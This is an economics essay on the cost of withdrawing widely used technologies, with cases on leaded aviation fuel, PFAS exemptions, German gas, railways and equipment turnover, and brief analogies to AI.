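The European Union requires authorisation to use tetraethyl lead in making fuel. Shell applied in June 2023, and the existing right to produce leaded aviation fuel was due to lapse in May 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Production continued while officials considered the application. Member states then backed it by 26 votes to none, with one abstention (IAOPA, a pilots' association, 2025). The decision secures supply until at least April 2032. Leaded aviation fuel remains legal in both the United States and the EU in 2026.

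Leaded aviation fuel may also disappear because Innospec, the company that once bribed officials to keep leaded petrol on sale, wants to stop making the lead additive. AVweb's *Innospec Wants To Discontinue Producing Tetraethyl Lead (TEL) By 2030* quotes the head of an American pilots' association, who said the company had promised to continue at least until 2030 and hoped the move to unleaded fuel would succeed. Other markets for the additive are very small compared with American aviation. When a substance has lost nearly all its uses, the remaining demand may be too small to support a factory.

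These cases suggest that whether an exemption expires by default matters almost as much as the chemistry. Inhaler makers had to justify their use of CFCs again or lose it, whereas exporters who fumigate for quarantine and pilots who burn leaded fuel could continue until someone acted to stop them. The technical problems also differed, so the default can't explain everything, but drug companies had a deadline to work towards, which fuel producers lacked for decades.

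### PFAS and the search for essential uses

PFAS are a much larger test of such exemptions. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), about 10,000 of these chemicals exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them. They repel water, grease and dirt and withstand heat and chemical attack, so manufacturers put them in rainwear, frying pans, medical devices, semiconductors, seals and explosives.

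In *The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out*, Cousins and colleagues (2019) proposed adapting the Montreal test by sorting uses of PFASs into three groups. Some uses, such as ski wax, are not essential to health, safety or the functioning of society. Others, such as most firefighting foams, are important but have alternatives. Essential uses, such as certain medical devices, have no established alternative yet. The groups are meant to change as new substitutes appear.

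The EU proposal is far broader than anything the Montreal Protocol's committees had to consider. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway submitted it in January 2023. It would ban the manufacture, sale and use of practically all PFAS, with mostly temporary exemptions for particular uses. Writing for the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), de la Flor Tejero (2026) reports in *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* that the first consultation drew more than 5,600 comments. The five governments had assessed 14 sectors in detail, and after reading the comments they added eight more, including printing, machinery, military equipment and "broader industrial uses".

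Two ECHA committees then disagreed about how many exemptions to allow. The law firm White & Case's summary, *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026), describes their March 2026 opinions. The risk committee wanted a nearly complete ban after 18 months. Of the many exemptions for particular sectors and uses, it supported only those for protective equipment, which would last 13.5 years. It also accepted in principle some general exemptions, such as those for spare parts and the active ingredients of medicines.

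The socio-economic committee preferred exemptions wherever the costs of a ban would exceed its benefits. It objected to granting them solely because no feasible alternative existed, and wanted officials to also consider emissions and the wider costs and benefits. This approach differs markedly from the Montreal test. It could exempt a use that few people would call essential if ending that use were expensive and prevented few emissions, and it could deny an exemption to a heavily polluting use even if no alternative existed.

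The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026). ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026) reports that the opinion supports a PFAS ban with justified exceptions and time to develop alternatives. The restriction is not yet law. ECHA is to send both opinions to the European Commission by the end of the year, then the Commission will propose the restriction and member states will vote on it. The legislation is planned for early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026).

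Campaigners worry that temporary exemptions will become permanent. EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026), from a federation of environmental groups, calls for few exemptions with strict time limits. Exemptions would also make enforcement harder, because finding PFAS in a product would no longer prove a violation. The European Court of Auditors found that a third of member states carry out no checks on the PFAS restrictions already in force under chemicals law.

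### How long can the list get?

The Montreal Protocol's exemption list stayed short because most uses of CFCs had substitutes before anyone needed to apply for an exemption, so the experts had to judge only the remaining uses. A committee that specialises in medicines can examine one kind of inhaler closely, down to the active ingredient and the country where patients will buy it.

White & Case reports that the socio-economic committee thought further PFAS exemptions might be necessary but could not specify them, partly because some uses remained unidentified. After the committee published its draft opinion, another 3,511 comments arrived from 44 countries within 60 days. Assessing each claim that a use has no substitute requires someone who understands that use, and the people who understand it best often work for the company asking for the exemption.

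Exemptions also tend to require further exemptions. A factory that is allowed to keep using a PFAS seal needs suppliers to make the seal and the chemical in it, and will later need spare parts. The EU proposal therefore includes separate exemptions for upstream suppliers, spare parts and PFAS manufacture.

Defenders of broad restrictions reasonably reply that regulators do not have to judge every use separately. The EU proposal treats thousands of chemicals as one group because nearly all of them, or the substances they break down into, are extremely persistent. It sorts their uses into sectors and gives most exemptions a standard length of either five or twelve years on top of the initial 18 months. The socio-economic committee considered the restriction workable and enforceable overall, provided it had suitable exemptions. The European auditors found that regulating chemicals a few at a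 time has left many PFAS without any controls. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also grouped uses, giving laboratory and analytical uses a single global exemption so that they did not have to rule on each one.

Grouping saves work, but it makes each decision cruder. The committee noted that the periods of five and twelve years were rather arbitrary. It would not support the general exemption for spare parts as drafted, partly because it would apply even where alternatives existed. For the eight sectors the committee had not evaluated in detail, the draft opinion recommended a temporary exemption for every use until someone could assess them. That is a sensible way to avoid accidental harm, but it would also give extra time to uses that have good substitutes.

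A general-purpose technology would make this problem much worse. Suppose a government banned electricity except for essential uses. Hospitals, water pumps and food storage would qualify, and so would the firms that supply and repair their equipment, the banks that pay those firms and the telephone networks that connect them. Officials could group these uses under a dozen headings, but the headings would cover most of the economy. Anyone who tried to list the essential uses of AI once most sectors depended on it would face the same difficulty.

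A government could instead list the uses it wants to end and leave everything else alone. Officials would have fewer cases to judge, and they could start with the uses whose loss would matter least, as France did when it banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing from 2026. This may well be the better policy for a technology with thousands of uses, but it only restricts the technology, because unlisted uses can continue and new ones can appear.

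## Breadth of use and the cost of losing an input

A long list of essential uses suggests that losing a technology would be costly, but it doesn't measure the cost. Economists often start with how much people spend on the technology, which can make some general-purpose technologies look less important than they are. Electricity sales in the United States are worth about 3% of GDP, roughly the same as Walmart's sales, according to EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021). If Walmart closed, its customers would go to other shops, whereas closing the power stations would force most shops to close too.

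### Hulten's theorem

For small changes, however, spending is the right measure. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, states that when one industry becomes slightly more or less productive, the effect on the whole economy depends only on that industry's sales as a share of GDP:

Δ log Y ≈ λ × Δ log A

Here Y is total output, A is the industry's productivity and λ is its sales divided by GDP. A small change in the logarithm of a quantity is almost the same as a percentage change in that quantity. A 1% fall in the productivity of electricity generation would therefore lower American output by about 0.03%, and so would a 1% fall in Walmart's productivity.

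The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which firms buy an input until the last unit adds only as much value as it costs. The price then measures what the economy would lose by having slightly less of the input. Labour and equipment are already where they are most useful, so moving a little of either barely changes output. The loss from a small cut in an input's supply is therefore roughly the input's share of spending multiplied by the size of the cut.

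But a price measures only the value of the last unit bought. Tap water is cheap because one more litre is worth little to someone who already has plenty, although nobody can live without the first few litres.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended the theorem to large shocks and showed that the change in an input's share of spending captures what the simple rule misses. When oil becomes scarce, buyers cannot easily do without it, so its price rises by more than the quantity falls and its share goes up. If Walmart ran into trouble, its share would go down. A better approximation uses the average of the shares before and after the shock:

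Δ log Y ≈ (λ + ½ Δλ) × Δ log A

In the 1970s, world spending on crude oil rose from about 2% of GDP to about 8%. The average of those two shares is 5%, two and a half times the starting share. Baqaee and Farhi's full calculation almost triples the estimated damage that the oil shocks did to world output.

Real markets also don't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. Many firms have fixed costs and need a minimum volume of sales to survive, so one firm's failure can cause its suppliers and customers to fail too. The details of supply chains can then change the effect of even a small shock.

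### A worked example

How badly the simple rule fails depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily users can replace one input with others. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when an input's price rises by 1% relative to other prices, users cut their use of it by 0.5% relative to other inputs. An elasticity near zero means they can hardly replace it.

Suppose an economy spends 5% of its output on one input and the rest on everything else, and the elasticity, σ, stays the same however scarce the input becomes. If the supply of that input falls to a fraction g of its old level and nothing else changes, output falls from 1 to

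Y = [0.05 × g^r + 0.95]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes Y = g^0.05. When σ is 0.5, r is −1, which makes the calculation easiest to do by hand. After a 90% cut, g is 0.1, so the bracket comes to 0.05/0.1 + 0.95 = 1.45, and output is 1/1.45, or 0.69. Output has therefore fallen by 31%, even though the input accounted for only 5% of costs before the cut.

| Cut in the input | Loss by the simple rule (5% × cut) | Loss at elasticity 1 | Loss at elasticity 0.5 | Loss at elasticity 0.1 |
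|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 44.2% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 10.9% | 31.0% | 86.1% |

An economy with an elasticity of 1 would be hard to tell from one with an elasticity of 0.5 after a 30% cut, but after a 90% cut the second has lost almost three times as much as the first. Experience of a mild shortage is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a severe one.

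The last uses of an input cost the most to remove because people give up the least valuable ones first. A city short of electricity would presumably switch off its lit advertising signs long before its hospital ventilators. At an elasticity of 0.5, one more unit of the input is worth about twice its original price after a 30% cut, and 48 times after a 90% cut.

As the input disappears completely, output in this model falls towards zero at any elasticity of 1 or below. Above 1, the loss has a limit. At an elasticity of 2, for example, losing all of the input would reduce output by just under 10%. Lead in petrol was like this, since refiners could supply the octane in other ways.

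The table uses a constant elasticity for convenience, so its bottom row is not a forecast. The true elasticity probably falls as a cut deepens, because users make the easy substitutions first, but a severe shortage also gives people a strong reason to invent new substitutes.

Breadth of use affects the elasticity. When an input with few uses becomes scarce, buyers can often switch to products made without it, as shoppers did when they gave up CFC sprays for roll-ons. If nearly every product depends on the input, buyers have few alternatives.

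### Factories rebuilt around the electric motor

The worked example also leaves out what users build around an input. Users change their own products, buildings and working methods to get the most from a new technology, which economists call co-invention. The economic historian Paul David studied how this happened in American factories, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, summarise and extend his account.

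The world's first large central power station opened in New York in 1882, but for decades most factories changed little. Jovanovic and Rousseau describe how, around 1900, textile mills in New England used an electric motor to turn the same shafts that a steam engine had turned. Other factories adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. Owners often just added motors to their existing equipment, because their old plants, designed for water or steam power, still worked and it didn't pay to replace them.

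This changed in the 1920s, when power was cheaper and firms were investing heavily in new plants. They could now give each machine its own motor, an arrangement called "unit drive". As late as 1919, electricity supplied only just over half of the power used in American manufacturing.

Unit drive also changed factory buildings. Without heavy overhead shafts, the walls needed less bracing, so factories could be lighter and have a single storey. Materials moved through the freer layout faster and with less backtracking, and engineers could alter one department without stopping the rest.

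Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1%. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the energy savings from electrification mattered less than the extra output that firms got from the same labour and capital.

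David and Wright credit changes in the labor market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers chose workers more carefully and kept them longer. This was partly related to electrification, because an electrified plant was more vulnerable to disruption and so needed reliable, experienced staff.

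Going back to steam would have become much harder between 1900 and 1930. In 1900 a mill owner who wanted to give up the electric motor could have connected a steam engine to the shaft the motor turned. By 1930 the owner of a new factory had no such shaft, and perhaps no walls strong enough to hold one. Removing the motors would have meant losing the use of the building and many of the machines as well.

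Electricity's share of spending can stay small while the loss from removing it grows, because each redesign makes the old source of power a worse replacement. Something similar happened with computers in banking. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg note that the banks themselves wrote most of the software for processing transactions and changed their procedures to suit it.

### Germany's loss of Russian gas

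Germany's loss of Russian natural gas in 2022 provided a good test of the theory. Gas accounted for about 1% of national expenditure but more than a quarter of the country's energy, and Russia had supplied 55% of it.

Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, forecast that stopping Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by between 0.5% and 3% in the short run, which they called "substantial but manageable". They used Baqaee and Farhi's methods in a model with 40 countries and 30 sectors. The largest loss in their results was 2.3%, which they rounded up to 3% because the model left out some effects, such as job losses that follow when households spend less.

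Studies funded by unions and business associations gave much higher figures. A union-financed institute forecast a loss of 6%, a study for the trade union federation estimated up to 12%, and one for a business association reached 12.7%. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, estimated 5.1%. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cut-off could destroy the country's prosperity, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

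The two sides disagreed mainly about the elasticity of substitution, or how easily other inputs could replace gas. The pessimists feared that less gas would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, less medicine and worse hospital care. If no substitution were possible, a 20% cut in gas would lower output by 20%. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) shows how much even slight substitution changes this result. With gas at 1% of spending, an elasticity of 0.05 reduces the loss from 20% to 2.7%. If the share were 2%, as it roughly is for oil, the loss would be 4.5%.

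The German government decided to keep importing Russian gas, but Russia began to cut supplies sharply in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline, Nord Stream 1, at the end of August. Moll and Schularick helped write the original forecast, so they are partly judging their own work in their retrospective, but its main figures are clear. German GDP grew by close to 2% over 2022 as a whole but shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter, then hardly changed in the first nine months of 2023.

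Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Extra imports from other countries, especially Norway, replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Consumption fell by 20%, which more than covered the rest and helped to fill storage. Industry used 26% less gas and households 17% less.

Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, glass and paper fell by nearly 20%, so the warnings from those industries had some basis. But output in the rest of manufacturing declined only slightly, and the predicted cascade did not occur.

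### Why Germany adapted better than many feared

Managers who said they could not replace gas were often right about a particular machine, but a whole economy has more options. Customers can buy different products, output can move to firms that use less gas, and manufacturers can import the materials that take the most gas to make. BASF, for example, reduced ammonia production at its main German site and brought ammonia in from elsewhere, including its own plant in the United States. Mertens and Müller, whom Moll and colleagues cite, found that only 300 products accounted for about 90% of German industry's gas use. They argue that imports can probably replace these products fairly easily, because companies trade them heavily on the world market.

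High prices gave everyone a reason to use less gas. Bachmann and colleagues had advised the government to let prices stay high, and it largely did. It gave each household a credit based on 80% of its past consumption instead of capping the price of gas. A family that turned down the heating kept the credit and saved the full market price of the gas it didn't burn.

Luck seems to have played a smaller part than people assumed. Moll and colleagues calculate that mild weather accounted for less than 13% of the fall in gas use in 2022. Power stations would normally have saved gas by burning other fuels, but French nuclear reactors were out of service and a drought had reduced hydroelectric output.

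The result is strong evidence against the forecasts of a 12% loss, since they could be right only if the economy would have grown by about 12% without the cut-off. It is less useful for distinguishing a loss of 1% from one of 3 or 4%, because nobody can observe how Germany would have done with Russian gas. GDP also doesn't measure all of the harm. When imported gas becomes more expensive, a country can produce as much as before and still be poorer, and German real wages fell sharply in 2022.

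To estimate the loss from a 30% fall in gas imports, the original paper assumed that gas would rise from 1.2% of national expenditure to 4.8%. The average of these shares is 3%, and the logarithm of 0.7 is about −0.36, so the extended form of Hulten's theorem gives a loss of roughly 1%. The guess about gas's share proved very accurate, as the share roughly quadrupled, from about 1% to 4%.

### Replacing a supplier and giving up gas

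Germany replaced Russian gas mostly with other gas. Its gas consumption fell by only a fifth, so it never had to give up gas in the uses where it was hardest to replace. For a 90% cut, the same simple function, with the elasticity still at 0.05, gives a loss of 87% of output. This extrapolates far beyond the evidence, but it shows how little we can learn from a 20% cut about giving up gas altogether.

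Several of Germany's adjustments also depended on others continuing to use fossil fuels. Germany imported ammonia made in the United States with American gas, and some German glassmakers switched their furnaces from gas to fuel oil. If every country had been giving up gas at once, Germany could not have turned to Norway for gas or imported the ammonia. Moll and colleagues similarly contrast climate policy, which reduces emissions everywhere, with the gas crisis, which removed one supplier. The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's AI model Claude is also a change of supplier, which an organisation can make without learning to work without AI.

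A full withdrawal could be easier than the German winter suggests if it happened slowly. Elasticities of substitution generally rise when people have longer to adjust, because they can replace a boiler or redesign a factory as well as turn down a thermostat. A country that phased out gas over 30 years could install heat pumps and insulate its buildings, which few households could do between June and December. But the remaining uses would still need acceptable replacements, and their cost is hard to judge from a winter in which most gas users still had gas.

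## The performance gap between a technology and its alternatives

The cost of giving up a technology for good depends on what people would use instead. One can express the performance gap for a single use in money alone by including the cost of making up for any lost quality. Adding up the gaps over all uses gives a figure for the whole technology, which economic historians call the social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines it by a simple formula:

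Social saving = (P₀ − P₁) × Q₁

A technology's social saving is (P₀ − P₁) × Q₁, where P₀ is the price of a service without the technology, P₁ is the price with it, and Q₁ is the quantity people use now that they have it. If a million people each pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. Historians usually express it as a share of national income.

A technology can be widespread and still have a small social saving. The economist Robert Fogel, who introduced the measure in the early 1960s, pointed out that railways could have taken all the traffic from canals by being only slightly cheaper. Their spread therefore didn't prove that American growth depended on them, although historians had treated it as proof. Fogel instead calculated what the United States would have paid to move its goods in 1890 without railways.

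### Fogel's canals and wagons

Fogel began with long-distance trade in wheat, corn, beef and pork. He estimated how much ten Midwestern markets shipped out and how much nearly 200 areas in the East and South brought in. He then compared the cost of shipping by rail and by water for a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes. He adjusted the water rates to include the costs of lost cargo, reloading, extra wagon trips, slower journeys and canals that froze in winter.

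Railways saved only 0.6% of gross national product, according to Lance Davis, an economic historian who reviewed Fogel's 1964 book. Davis admired the method but pointed out that Fogel assumed he knew the cheapest routes and never solved the optimisation problem he had set up to find them.

The loss on shorter trips from farm to market was harder to estimate because many farms were far from water. Wagon transport was so expensive that moving a crop could cost more than the crop was worth. Fogel therefore assumed that farmers would abandon such land and counted its lost value, which brought the loss on short trips to 2.1% of GNP. He also studied the gradients and designed 37 new canals totaling 5,000 miles. With these canals and better roads, the loss on short trips fell to about 1% of GNP.

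Without the new canals and roads, the two parts add up to 2.7% of GNP. A rough extension to all freight gives at most 4.7%. Davis describes the result as a three-month delay, since Americans without railways would have reached the average income of 1 January 1890 by 31 March.

Fogel's figure was small because the United States had canals, and railways were worth most where they replaced wagons. Fogel calculated that the saving would have exceeded a third of national income if wagons had been the only alternative. Leunig reports estimates of 20–40% for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals. Comparisons between countries are rough, since even for the United States in 1890 another historian, Albert Fishlow, arrived at about twice Fogel's figure. Fishlow also found that the busy trunk lines produced only 8% of the total saving, because most of them followed routes that already had good canals.

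### Letting the rest of the economy change

Fogel's method assumes that shippers would have sent the same tonnage at any price. They would have sent less at higher prices, so the formula overstates the loss. Fogel later calculated that his agricultural figure would be 28% lower if each 1% rise in freight rates reduced shipments by 1%. He accepted this overstatement because he wanted an upper bound. If railways were not indispensable even by this high estimate, a more realistic one could only strengthen his case.

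Paul David, the historian of the electric motor, objected in 1969 that the estimated social saving from railways was not an upper bound on their benefit. Cheap transport let other industries grow, and some of them could produce more cheaply at a larger scale. He suggested that the full benefit might be ten times the social saving but named no such industry. Leunig gives the example of Sears, a mail-order company whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages. Sears needed fast, reliable delivery to customers nationwide, which canals could not provide. Without railways it would have been much smaller and had higher costs.

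In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) allowed trade and population to shift. They mapped the rail and water networks and calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. They used these routes to calculate each county's market access, which is higher when a county can trade cheaply with many large markets. A new line can improve market access for a county hundreds of miles away. They estimated how much farmland rose in value as market access improved between 1870 and 1890.

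Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that removing every railway in 1890 would have reduced the value of American farmland by 60%, and that new canals or better country roads would have prevented little of this loss. But income from farmland was only a small part of national income, so the annual loss would have been 3.2% of GNP, not far from Fogel's estimate of 2.7%.

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) reached a much larger figure by dropping the assumption that markets were efficient. In census records, manufacturers in the average county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. In the competitive markets that Hulten's theorem assumes, the last dollar of sales costs a full dollar to produce, so society loses almost nothing without it. Hornbeck and Rotemberg attribute this 20-cent gap to market power, scarce credit and other distortions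 that kept firms too small. If they are right, society loses about 20 cents for each dollar of production that disappears when transport becomes more expensive, on top of the higher freight bills.

They estimate that national productivity, measured as the value of output minus the cost of inputs, would have been 26.7% lower in 1890 without railways. Most of this loss comes from multiplying three numbers together. The first is the average gap between the value of inputs and their cost across the economy, which was 13.2% of sales. The second is the fall in inputs without railways, which would have been 1.11 in logarithms, or about two thirds. The third is the ratio of total sales to national income, which was about 1.6 because firms also sell to one another.

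0.132 × 1.11 × 1.6 = 0.234

This is a fall of about 21%. The rest arises because production would have shifted towards counties where the gap was smaller.

Inputs fall so far because the model assumes that people leave the country, or never arrive, until those who remain are as well paid as before, which leaves the population 66% smaller. The table shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

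| Change to the United States of 1890 | Fall in national productivity |
|---|---|
| No railways; population free to fall | 26.7% |
| No railways but Fogel's extra canals; population free to fall | 23.5% |
| No railways; population 33% smaller | 14% |
| Railways at twice the freight rates; population free to fall | 8.7% |
| No railways; population unchanged | 5.5% |

The last row is probably the closest comparison for a country that already depends on a technology, because its people already live there. Adding Fogel's 2.7% for the direct cost of transport brings the loss to 8.2%, about three times his estimate. Workers would lose more, with real wages 32.7% lower, because the same number of people would have to crowd into the areas with good water transport.

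Hornbeck and Rotemberg make a strong case that Fogel's figure was not an upper bound, but the size of the correction is uncertain. Their largest estimate, 26.7%, has a narrow statistical margin of error (roughly 25–27%), but that margin doesn't cover the possibility that the missing 20 cents partly reflects costs the census failed to record. The estimate would fall to 16.5% if the distortions existed only in manufacturing, and to zero if there were none.

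All these studies also compare the real economy of 1890 with a hypothetical one that had fully adapted to life without railways, and none includes the cost of the transition.

### Why the gap widens

Fogel had to estimate what canals would cost in 1890, long after engineers had stopped trying to improve them. He assumed that canal rates would have stayed the same, although Davis notes that busier canals might have become cheaper. Any technology that displaces its rivals creates this problem, because investors and engineers work on the winner while the alternatives stay roughly as they were.

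The social saving of a general-purpose technology can therefore start very small. Leunig cites an estimate that steam engines were worth only about 0.2% of British GDP in 1800, when there were still few of them and water wheels could have replaced many. He expects the figure would be much higher for a later date. Engines became cheaper to run, and Britain eventually used more steam power than its rivers could have supplied.

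The economist Brian Arthur modelled how one technology's lead over another grows, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in an article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology benefits them more at that moment. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each adoption makes the chosen technology better for later users.

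For a user who naturally prefers B, the payoffs are:

- from A: a + s × n(A)
- from B: b + s × n(B)

Here a and b are the payoffs before anyone has adopted either technology, with b larger than a. The number of people who have already chosen each one is n, and s is the value that each of them adds. This user will switch to A once

n(A) − n(B) > (b − a) / s

Suppose that people who naturally prefer technology B start with a payoff of 10 from B and 8 from technology A, that people who naturally prefer A start with the reverse, and that each adoption of a technology raises its payoff by 0.1. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, new users who naturally prefer B will choose A. If more of A's supporters happen to arrive early, A may soon have 60 users and B 39. The next person who naturally prefers B would get 14 from A and only 13.9 from B, and so chooses A. Everyone after that does the same, and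 B stops improving.

After another hundred people adopt A, it offers B's natural supporters 24, while B still offers them 13.9. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 would have kept the first deserter with B, but now it would take more than 10.1. If B had been the one to attract 160 users, it would have offered these people 26, which is more than A offers, so the whole gap exists for them because so few people adopted B.

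Arthur concludes that a small subsidy to the losing technology achieves nothing, while a large one can tip the whole market and drive out the leader. He meant this as a warning to governments that want two technologies to coexist, such as road and rail. But a government trying to end the use of the leading technology would want the market to tip. Even in his model, lock-in is not inevitable, because both technologies can survive if the gains from further adoption level off.

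### The dispute over lock-in

Arthur's examples include the QWERTY keyboard, which beat faster layouts, and the petrol car, which beat steam. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* adds the VHS video recorder. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed the best-known of these stories. They found that the main evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard came from tests involving its inventor, August Dvorak. They also argued that VHS won largely because buyers cared about its longer recording time.

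The sceptics also define lock-in more strictly. According to an encyclopedia entry on path dependence published by FindLaw, the term should apply only where a superior alternative exists, people know about it and switching would not cost much. If switching is expensive, keeping the existing technology may be sensible.

This dispute is about whether the market chose badly. Anyone who wants to withdraw a harmful technology faces the performance gap either way, but how long it lasts depends on which side is right. If the alternative lags because it was neglected, a government can support it for some years until it catches up, and then stop. If the leading technology won because it was better, the gap will probably remain, and society will have to keep accepting worse performance. These cases are hard to tell apart in advance because no one knows how good an undeveloped technology would have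 become.

### Narrowing the gap before a ban

Banning a product costs little when the gap between it and its alternatives is small, even if people use a lot of it. For most uses of CFCs, for example, substitutes added little to the price of the finished product. If the gap is large, a government can pay to develop the alternative first and ban the product later, when doing so costs less. Support for solar and wind power, which were once far more expensive than coal, has worked partly in this way.

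An alternative can be worse than the technology it replaces and still avoid most of the loss from giving that technology up. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that keeping the railways but doubling their rates would have avoided 67% of the loss from having no railways. Another form of transport that went everywhere the trains did, at twice the price, would presumably have done about as well. Fogel's extra canals would have avoided only 12%, probably because much of the country would still have relied on wagons. A government with a limited budget for alternatives would therefore do best to spend it on the uses whose existing substitutes are worst, even if these account for only a small part of total use.

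## How long equipment lasts and how fast it can be replaced

Most owners keep their old equipment until it wears out, even after a good alternative goes on sale. Economists call the gradual replacement of equipment and buildings capital stock turnover. It sets the pace of a phase-out unless a government persuades or forces owners to convert or scrap things that still work.

### The arithmetic of turnover

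If a type of equipment lasts L years and people buy it at a steady rate, about 1/L of the stock wears out each year. For a 20-year life, that is 5%. If every new purchase were clean starting tomorrow, the last of the old units would wear out in 20 years.

Sales also take time to change. If clean models rise evenly from none of new sales to all of them over ten years, they average half of sales during that decade. With 5% of the stock replaced each year, clean models would replace 10 × 5% × ½ = 25% of it in that time.

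| Year | Clean share of new sales | Old units as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 94% |
| 10 | 100% | 75% |
| 15 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 25% |
| 25 | 100% | 6% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% |

Buyers purchase the last old units just before year 10 and keep them for 20 years, so some remain in use until year 30. Progress looks greater in sales figures than it is in the equipment people use. In year 5, half of all buyers choose the clean model, but 94% of the units in use are still old ones.

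The example assumes that every unit lasts exactly 20 years and that the number of units stays the same. Real lifespans vary, and a few units last decades longer than the rest. In a growing market, clean units make up a large share of the stock sooner, but the old ones don't disappear any faster.

### What early retirement costs

Paying or ordering owners to scrap old units would speed this up, but the cost depends heavily on the timing. One simple measure of the waste is the unused part of each unit's life, so scrapping a 15-year-old unit wastes a quarter of its price. In the example, scrapping every old unit in year 10 would waste 29% of the whole stock's purchase price. Scrapping them in year 20 would waste only 4%, because fewer old units remain and they have little more than three years left on average, and it would still end their use ten years early. The later date would also be easier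 for manufacturers, who would have to supply five years' worth of normal sales at once instead of fifteen.

Owners compare the full cost of a new machine with only the running cost of the one they have, because the money they spent on the old machine is gone whether they keep it or not. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $50 per megawatt-hour, $20 for construction and $30 for fuel and upkeep, while a new wind farm can supply it for $40. A company choosing between two new plants would build the wind farm, but a company that already owns the coal plant will keep running it because doing so is $10 cheaper. A carbon charge or a large repair bill could eliminate that $10 advantage.

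### Lifetimes from phones to streets

The table gives typical lifetimes. The figures for cars, power stations and industrial boilers are the historical averages used in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). The other figures are rougher and measure different things.

| Equipment | Typical life | What the figure measures |
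|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 3–4 years | Time until the owner buys another |
| Servers and AI chips | 4–6 years | Period over which companies write off the cost |
| Cars | 15 years | Historical average |
| Household boilers | About 15 years | Service life |
| Power stations and industrial boilers | 40 years | Historical average |
| Blast furnaces | About 40 years | Service life, with a new lining every 15–20 years |
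| Buildings | 50 to over 100 years | Time until demolition |
| Street layouts | Centuries | Survival of the street plan |

Streets can outlast everything built along them. The Great Fire of 1666 destroyed most of the City of London, and Londoners rebuilt it largely on the old street plan because people still owned the plots. AI chips are short-lived, which removes one obstacle to giving them up, but the buildings and power lines that serve them last much longer.

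A structure's long life delays a phase-out less when its owner can replace one part of it. A house may stand for a century, but its boiler needs replacing several times in that period. The phase-out of leaded petrol benefited from this more than almost any other, because most drivers could use unleaded in their existing cars.

Owners also have some choice in how long equipment lasts. Tsinghua University's *Development of Global Energy Infrastructure Emissions Database (GID)* (2023) assumes that power stations, steelworks and cement plants last 40 years on average, but many coal plants run for longer. Coal units more than 40 years old emitted 1.15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2021, up from 0.04 billion in 1990. About 69% of the 2021 figure came from the OECD and EU countries, where companies had mostly stopped building coal plants but kept many old ones open. Refurbishment can also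 extend the life of equipment in heavy industry, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Heavy industry*. A steelmaker that pays to reline a blast furnace has a reason to use it for another 15 years or more.

### Committed emissions

Climate researchers use equipment lifetimes to estimate how much carbon dioxide the world will emit from the machines it already has. They call these committed emissions, and the Tsinghua report gives the basic formula:

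Committed emissions = annual emissions × (expected lifetime − age), added up over all equipment

For example, a 12-year-old power station that emits 4 million tonnes a year and runs until it is 40 has committed emissions of 4 × 28 = 112 million tonnes.

*Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (2010), by Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews, gave the first comprehensive estimate of how much CO2 existing equipment would emit. They assumed that nobody would build another device that burned fossil fuel and that existing devices would run for their normal lives. Those devices would emit about 496 billion tonnes of CO2, which would have kept warming to about 1.3°C. They concluded that the most threatening equipment had not yet been built.

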